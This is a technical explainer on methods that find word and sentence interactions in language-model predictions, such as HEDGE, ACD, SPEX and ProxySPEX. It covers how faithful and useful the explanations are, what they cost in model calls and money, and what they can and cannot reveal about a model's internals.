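| Hiding both symbols at once | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Archipelago scores either perfectly or worse than chance depending on the replacement, even though the LSTM and its rule stay the same. The two Shapley-based indices are more dependable, but they are also sometimes wrong when the replacement is zeros, a common choice of mask.

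A harder language consists of nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket must match the correct closing one. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.56 when hidden brackets were replaced with zeros. Replacing each hidden bracket with one of the other type raised the score to 1.00, because this preserves the structure of the string. English has no obvious equivalent of this replacement.

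Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa on real sentences, using it to judge whether they were grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a parse. The best combination scored 0.76, well above chance. Zeros were now among the best replacements, though they had been a poor choice for the artificial languages. Either success on artificial languages doesn't carry over to English, or RoBERTa relies on the parse less than expected, and the experiment doesn't show which.

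Researchers can compromise between artificial languages and ordinary text by adding an artificial shortcut to normal training data, so that they know which cues the model is using. Jumelet and Zuidema describe earlier studies that did this. To test whether a method finds interactions, a researcher could relabel every review that contains both "Tuesday" and "harbour" as negative, retrain the classifier, and check that it follows the rule only when both words are present. A good method should then find that pair. This tests the method on realistic text, but it doesn't validate any particular explanation of the original classifier.

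### What the human studies measured

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds utility as a third quality of explanations, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people do what they want. The main human studies of hierarchical explanations measured plausibility or utility.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could guess a model's prediction from the word or phrase that each explanation method ranked as most important. They used 100 film reviews and recruited nine people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each review and method, the participants answered "positive", "negative" or, if they couldn't tell, "N/A". The coherence score is the share of answers that matched the model's prediction. For an LSTM, it was 0.89 with HEDGE, 0.85 with LIME, 0.82 with leave-one-out and 0.68 with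 ACD.

The gap between HEDGE and LIME is four reviews out of 100, which could easily be chance. HEDGE also had an advantage because it could show up to five words, while LIME showed single words. In the example from the instructions, a reader can learn more about the review from "not a bad" than from "bad". A random phrase of the same length would have been a useful control.

An explanation can score high on coherence without being faithful to the model. Each method has access to the model's predicted label, so a method that always showed the most positive phrase in a review the model labelled positive would help people guess the label, even if the model had relied on something else. HEDGE's coherence was only 0.75 for BERT, the most accurate of the three classifiers. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It could also mean that HEDGE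 explains BERT less well, or that it correctly identifies evidence that people find unconvincing.

Singh and colleagues tested ACD by asking 11 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class to identify the more accurate of two models. They made the weaker model by shuffling 25% of the better model's weights, which lowered accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question included one example that only the better model got right and one that only the weaker model got right, so the students couldn't just count correct answers.

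On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD and with contextual decomposition, the scoring method inside ACD. The difference between those two was not significant, so the study gives no clear evidence that the hierarchy itself helped. But the students ranked ACD significantly higher than all the other methods, including contextual decomposition, for how much it made them trust the model. This is worrying for a tool meant to reveal mistakes, because the hierarchy increased the students' trust without measurably improving their judgement.

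Tsang and colleagues tested which explanation people preferred. They recruited 60 participants on Mechanical Turk and used 40 sentences, each judged by five people. Participants chose between LIME's word scores and a nearly identical version in which Mahé had joined some of the words into one interaction. The majority preferred Mahé's version for 26 of the 40 sentences (65%), with a reported p-value of 0.029. That value matches an approximate one-sided test, but an exact two-sided test gives about 0.08, so the evidence for a preference is suggestive at best. Participants also could not check which version described the LSTM more accurately.

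Other results suggest that human approval is a poor guide to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates with how well the same explanations matched words that people had marked as important. Across about 400 texts for each of three models, the correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04, although a sample that small could miss a weak relationship. Sun and colleagues also describe a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and the effect of removing the explanation. The phrase pairs that did poorly in their removal test still helped a second model reproduce the first model's answers, raising its score by up to 7.9 points out of 100.

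Sun and colleagues argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful because they can't observe the model's reasoning. They recommend running automatic tests first and showing people only the explanations that pass, since a convincing but false explanation can hide a model's flaws. That order makes sense, although the automatic tests need their own controls.

### A short checklist

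1. **Repeat the method with new random masks.** Keep the text and the model unchanged, so that any difference comes from the method. Rewording the text is a less direct test, because the model may really switch to different evidence. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* demonstrates this with a model that first selects a few words and then predicts from those alone. For 31.8% of film reviews, the researchers could change about 10% of the words to synonyms and make the model select entirely different words while predicting the same label.

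2. **Change the type of mask.** If the first run used padding, try deletion or replacement words and see whether the top groups survive.

3. **Check the predictions near the full text.** Hide each feature on its own, then hide the pairs with the highest scores. Compare the model's outputs with what the explanation predicts.

4. **Compare the hierarchy with random ones.** Use the same scoring rule and group sizes. If the real hierarchy doesn't clearly beat most of them, its structure adds nothing that the test can detect.

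5. **Edit the text to test the top group.** Replace the words with ordinary alternatives, one at a time and then together, so that the model never receives a masked input. For "never" and "fails", the four versions are "never fails to impress", "often fails to impress", "never manages to impress" and "often manages to impress". If the two words really interact as the explanation claims, the first and last versions should be positive and the middle two negative. Write down the expected result before running the model, and make the same kind of edits to a pair that the explanation ranks low.

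## Choosing a method for a given text length and budget

The number of features matters most when choosing a method because it determines how many model calls each method needs. The choice also depends on which model outputs the user can access and whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Model calls at four lengths

| Method | 10 features | 20 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
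|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| HE with leave-one-out | 92 | 382 | 9,902 | 999,002 |
| HEDGE, at most | 720 | 3,040 | 79,200 | 7,992,000 |
| SPEX | 16,128 | 21,504 | 31,488 | 43,008 |
| ProxySPEX | 66–266 | 173–691 | 1,329–5,315 | 19,932–79,726 |

The table makes these assumptions:

- HE builds the full hierarchy and reuses every output it has stored.
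- HEDGE uses one neighbouring span on each side and doesn't reuse earlier scores.
- SPEX uses its published settings and standard BCH code sizes. Butler and colleagues give a rounder figure of about 20,000 calls for 100 features.
- ProxySPEX uses 2 to 8 times n·log₂ n masks. Butler and colleagues took this range from the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and call it a heuristic.
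- Nothing is set aside for testing. Measuring R² on 1,000 new masks, as Butler and colleagues did, adds 1,000 calls.

Methods that make the same number of calls can differ in accuracy and may measure different things, so the number of calls alone isn't enough to choose between them. HE takes fewer calls than the upper ProxySPEX setting for texts of up to 44 features. But HE builds a hierarchy by testing pairs of groups with the rest of the text visible, while ProxySPEX produces a list of groups by estimating effects averaged over texts with about half the features hidden.

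### From calls to time and money

The table below assumes an input of 100 sentences and 3,000 tokens, and a price of $1 per million input tokens. That price is a round number, not a provider's quote, and the costs scale in proportion to it.

| Method | Input tokens | Cost | Time at ten calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 4–16 million | $4–16 | 2–9 minutes |
| HE with leave-one-out | 30 million | $30 | 17 minutes |
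| SPEX | 94 million | $94 | 52 minutes |
| HEDGE, at most | 238 million | $238 | 2.2 hours |

These estimates assume that a mask token replaces each hidden token. Deleting the hidden text instead would roughly halve the compute for SPEX and ProxySPEX, but reduce it much less for HE, which hides only a few sentences in most of its calls.

SPEX and ProxySPEX choose all their masks in advance, so a user who can send 100 calls a second instead of ten finishes in a tenth of the time. HE can send its first 5,051 calls together, but the other 4,851 come in 98 rounds, and each round has to wait for the previous merge.

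A user with a suitable graphics card can run an open model instead. Butler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100, and it answered 120 multiple-choice history questions in about 1.7 seconds, or about 70 prompts a second. At that rate, 5,315 calls take 75 seconds and 31,488 take seven and a half minutes. Longer prompts would be slower.

Fitting the trees takes extra time but no model calls. Butler and colleagues ran 90 fits per text, five for each of 18 combinations of settings. Thies and colleagues found a faster option for ProxySHAP. When the number of model calls was small or moderate, fixed settings based on those that had often worked well did about as well as full tuning.

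### What access each method needs

| Access to the model | Methods available |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | ACD, CD-T, SCD, PE and phrase pairs based on attention |
| Probabilities or logits | Exhaustive search, HE, HEDGE, SOC, SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP |
| Text only | The same masking methods, with a score calculated from sampled answers |

Explaining a generated answer requires a service that returns the probability of the original answer, even when the masked prompt makes another answer more likely. Explaining the answer to a true-or-false question requires only the first token's probabilities, so Kang and colleagues could run SPEX on GPT-4o mini without access to its internals.

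When the model returns only text, ProxySPEX has a large advantage over HE. Suppose the model answers "true" half the time, and the user samples one answer per mask and scores it 1 or 0. Each score then has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. HE calculates an interaction from four scores, so its noise is 1, as large as the whole range of the scores. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks, so with 2,835 masks the noise from sampling answers is about 0.009 for the coefficient and 0.04 for the pair's interaction. New masks are therefore a better use of text-only calls than repeats of old ones, unless the method depends on individual outputs.

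### A 12-word review

Exhaustive search is best for a 12-word review. It takes 4,096 calls, which is under seven minutes at ten calls a second, and costs about 25 cents if each prompt has 60 tokens. SPEX would take 21,504 calls and find less.

Once the user has all the outputs, they can compute every interaction index exactly and build both the HE and HEDGE hierarchies without calling the model again. HE is the better one to show first because it keeps negative interactions such as "not good" together. Its first few merges are worth comparing with the Banzhaf interactions, which average over all contexts. If a pair is strong in one and weak in the other, the rest of the review affects how those words interact, and the reader should see both numbers.

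If even 4,096 calls are too many, you can use HE alone, which takes 134. For a review of 20 or 25 words, you can also treat uninformative words such as "the" as fixed background, or join related words into phrases. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that its main conclusions about models stayed the same with both shortcuts. That supports using them in studies of many texts, but they could hide an important interaction in a single review.

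### A 60-sentence question-answering context

With sentences as features, ProxySPEX takes 709 to 2,835 calls, HE takes 3,542, SPEX takes 27,648 and HEDGE takes up to 28,320. ProxySPEX with 2,835 calls is the best choice here. Butler and colleagues tested it on inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, which is close to this length, and it works better than HE when two sentences contain the same fact. HE hides at most two sentences in its first round, so it can miss a fact that appears three times.

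ProxySPEX returns a list of Fourier coefficients, which the user can turn into a hierarchy without calling the model again. Start with each sentence as its own group. The joining score for groups A and B is

J(A, B) = 4 Σ F(K),

where the sum covers every set K that lies inside A and B together and contains an odd number of features from each. This is the interaction between the two groups, averaged over masks that give every other feature an even chance of being hidden. The remaining coefficients cancel out. Merge the two groups with the largest absolute score, recalculate, and repeat.

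For "never" and "fails" in the invented phrase, J is the Banzhaf interaction, 4 × 1.125 = 4.5. For "never fails" and "impress", the sum includes the coefficients of "never, impress" and "fails, impress", so J is 4 × (0.125 − 0.125) = 0. The average effect of adding a whole group is −2 times the sum of the coefficients of its subsets with an odd number of words. This gives 1 for "never fails", 1.75 for "impress" and 3 for the whole phrase.

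The same calculation works on sentences that are far apart. Suppose the answer depends on sentences 7, 31 and 52, and the pairwise coefficients are 0.30 for 7 and 31, 0.10 for 31 and 52, and 0.05 for 7 and 52. Sentences 7 and 31 merge first, with a score of 4 × 0.30 = 1.2. Sentence 52 then joins them with a score of 4 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.6. The other 57 sentences can stay separate until the last step, because their scores are so small that the order of merging them would only reflect noise.

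Kang et al. and Butler et al. evaluated the groups their methods found but didn't build nested hierarchies from them. Both teams describe interactions as hard to read and call for better ways to visualise and process them. Their results support only the coefficients, so anyone who builds a hierarchy from them should treat it as untested and compare it with random hierarchies.

A second check is to run HE on the model itself, using only the 20 sentences that appear most often in strong groups and leaving the other 40 visible. This takes 382 calls. If both hierarchies start with the same merges, the interactions are probably also present near the full text. If a pair is strong in ProxySPEX but has no interaction in HE, another sentence may be supplying the same information. The whole analysis, including 1,000 masks for measuring R², takes 4,217 calls. At 1,500 tokens per prompt and the assumed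 price, it costs about $6 and takes seven minutes.

### A 1,000-word prompt

Using every word as a feature takes 43,008 model calls with SPEX, or about 20,000 to 80,000 with ProxySPEX. The evidence for SPEX is stronger at this length, because Kang and colleagues ran it on inputs of about 1,000 features, while the longest ProxySPEX inputs had 512 words. With 1,300 tokens per prompt, SPEX costs about $56 and takes 72 minutes.

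Working from sentences to words usually takes far fewer calls. If the prompt has 50 sentences, ProxySPEX takes up to 2,258 calls to find groups of sentences. Splitting three of those sentences into 20 words each gives 107 features (60 words and 47 whole sentences). The second run takes up to 5,771 calls, so the two runs together take up to 8,029, which cost about $10 and take 13 minutes.

How often a sentence appears in strong groups is a better guide to whether to split it than its own score, because a sentence with a small score can still be part of a large interaction. Splitting one or two low-scoring sentences as well would help show whether the first run missed anything. The second run can't find an interaction between single words in two sentences that both stayed whole. If such an interaction could change the conclusion, for example when one word in a contract's definitions changes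 the meaning of a clause far below it, the word-level SPEX run is worth the extra computation.

The joining score J also works on the mixed features, so a word from one sentence can merge with a word from another, or with a whole sentence. The ProxySPEX experiments didn't test hierarchies of this kind or a mixture of words and sentences. A tree with 107 leaves is hard to read, so it makes sense to show only the ten or so strongest merges and check each against the model. Checking a merge means hiding each of its two groups alone and then both together, which takes at most 31 model calls for ten merges.

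### Explaining an answer the model has already given

Scoring only the original answer doesn't show what the model would have answered instead. Suppose the model says "Paris" when the right answer is "Lyon". Hiding a pair of sentences might make "Paris" less likely because probability shifts to "Lyon", or because the remaining text no longer makes the question clear. A better value function is the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Lyon", which shows which sentences favoured the wrong answer over the right one.

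If a group of words affects only one sentence of a ten-sentence answer, averaging over the whole answer divides its effect by about ten. Scoring that sentence alone avoids this problem. The published question-answering results are of little use for long answers, because Butler and colleagues told the model to keep its answers as short as possible.

Most tests also used small models. HE was tested on BERT, HEDGE on BERT and older networks, and the language models in the main SPEX and ProxySPEX tests had at most 8 billion parameters. Newer studies of interactions include models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the tests on the largest models used short questions and considered every possible mask, so they don't show whether sparse search works on long prompts with much larger models. Someone explaining such a model should expect to check R² and try more masks before trusting the groups.

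### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and explanation methods tend to give that reasoning most of the credit for the answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this on a task that requires finding several facts scattered through a long text. They had Qwen-3 8B answer with and without reasoning first, and it was correct both times. They then used AttnLRP, which passes credit backward through the network from the answer to earlier tokens.

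The reasoning received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as it grew longer. Pan and colleagues also ranked the tokens of the original input and measured what share of the important ones were in the top 10%. This share was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would find 10% on average, so when the model reasoned first, the method was no better than chance at locating the evidence.

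Masking can fail in the same way. Suppose a prompt says that Ben is 10 and Ann is three years older, and the model's reasoning includes "Ann is 13". If the user masks both facts but keeps the reasoning, "13" remains a very likely answer. Both facts then seem irrelevant, and their interaction is close to zero.

Generating new reasoning for every mask solves this, because the measurement then includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning, but it is noisier and more expensive. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call, 2,835 masks produce about 5.7 million output tokens, and providers usually charge more for output than for input.

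FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, instead traces credit back in steps. It first scores all earlier tokens by their contribution to the answer, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights to trace that reasoning back to what came before it. Even one extra step improved the results. FlashTrace handles a whole stretch of text in a single pass, which made it over 130 times as fast as existing methods. However, it needs access to the model's internals and scores single tokens rather than interactions.

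Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph of how much each generated part depends on the prompt and on everything generated before it, then add up the influence along the graph's paths. They report average faithfulness gains of up to 40%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem in models that reason about images, and also follows indirect paths. Because the two studies agree, the problem is probably general and not limited to one model.

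A user could apply the same idea to interactions. The first run would treat the sentences of the reasoning as features and find which ones together produce the answer. The second would treat the prompt's sentences as features and score the probability of those reasoning sentences. In the example, the second run could find the interaction between the two ages. Errors in the first run would carry over to the second, so the user should finish by changing the facts in the prompt and letting the model answer again from the beginning.

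### Interactions change when the prompt's format changes

The unstable interactions in the question about which animal doesn't lay eggs come from a study of 50 open models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gave the models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. It measures how much an interaction changes between two formats as

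|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2],

where I and I′ are its scaled values in the two formats. The study averages this over all interactions that are strong in at least one format. An unchanged interaction scores 0, one that doubles or halves scores 0.67, and one that disappears or changes sign scores 2, the maximum.

The averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a great deal. This measure can exaggerate small changes, because an interaction that falls from just above the threshold to slightly below zero scores 2, the same as one that completely reverses. But the models with higher scores also changed their answers more often, which suggests the measure captures something about their behaviour.

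Four factors went with more stable interactions:

- fine-tuning the model to follow instructions;
- a larger model within the same family;
- a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, instead of a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them;
- worked examples in the prompt, with most of the gain coming from the first one.

All four mainly stabilised interactions among few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable and improved little. The study attributes this to models' difficulty in learning stable complex patterns, but some of the instability may come from how the interactions are calculated. Plain Möbius coefficients amplify small independent changes in the outputs by a factor of about 23 for nine words and 2 for a pair. These figures don't apply exactly to the study, which uses a different procedure that favours sparse results.

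On either account, an explanation should present pairs and triples of words first, and include a group of eight or nine words only if that group still appears when the format changes.

### Does one word influence another?

An ordinary interaction score has no direction, so "never" and "fails" share a single score. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, add a direction by explaining a word's score instead of the model's output. They take any method that scores single words, mask other parts of the text, and record how the score of word i changes. The influence of word j on word i is j's Shapley value for those changes. These influences, plus the score that word i gets on its own, add up to word i's original score.

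In the invented phrase, the SHAP score of 1.33 for "never" splits into −1 from the word alone, 2.17 from "fails" and 0.17 from "impress". This is why "never" has a positive score even though it lowers the output by itself. The influence of "never" on "fails" is also 2.17, because SHAP-based influence between two words is always the same in both directions.

Direction appears only with other scoring methods. Baniecki and colleagues analyse the function x₁ + x₁x₂². With SHAP, the two features influence each other equally. With a method that multiplies each feature by the output's sensitivity to it, x₁ influences x₂ twice as much as x₂ influences x₁. The direction therefore partly reflects the scoring method, and reading it as one word causing the model to process another would be a mistake.

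The language tests used eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and scored words with AttnLRP. In a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan, the method paired "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". In a radiology report, "pulmonary" mattered more when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" would have mattered more without "pulmonary". Baniecki and colleagues describe these tests as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and say comparing methods properly would also require measuring faithfulness.

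This version needs the model's internals and 32(d − 1) masked prompts for d tokens, or 3,168 for 100 tokens. It leaves out the tokens the model generates, so it doesn't solve the problem with reasoning. It is most useful for finding out why a word has a surprising score after a simpler method has identified the word.

### What an interaction can't reveal about the inside of the model

Two networks can have the same interactions but compute them differently. Let a be 1 if "never" is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for "fails". One network computes ReLU(a + b − 1), using a single unit that responds only when both words are present. Another computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b), which responds to "never" but cancels that response if "fails" is missing. Both networks output 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Every interaction index gives them identical scores because it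 is calculated from those outputs.

Adding up the interactions of any function reproduces its output on every masked input, even if the function is just a table that stores an output for each mask. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses this match to argue that interactions can count as the model's internal logic. But the match follows from the formula for interactions, so it isn't evidence about how the model works. Finding that only a few interactions are strong does reveal something about the model's behaviour, but not which computation produced it.

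Butler and colleagues are more careful. They say their method finds which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave how the model uses them to research on its internals. They also applied ProxySPEX inside a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using attention heads as features instead of words. For each of three groups of three consecutive layers, with 96 heads per group, they switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions each time.

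Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers than in earlier ones. The model stayed more accurate on new questions when Butler and colleagues used the results to decide which heads to remove than when they used a linear formula or the best of 5,000 random sets. This is direct evidence that certain heads matter together for that task. A researcher would still have to trace the signals passing through those heads to learn what they compute or which words they combine.
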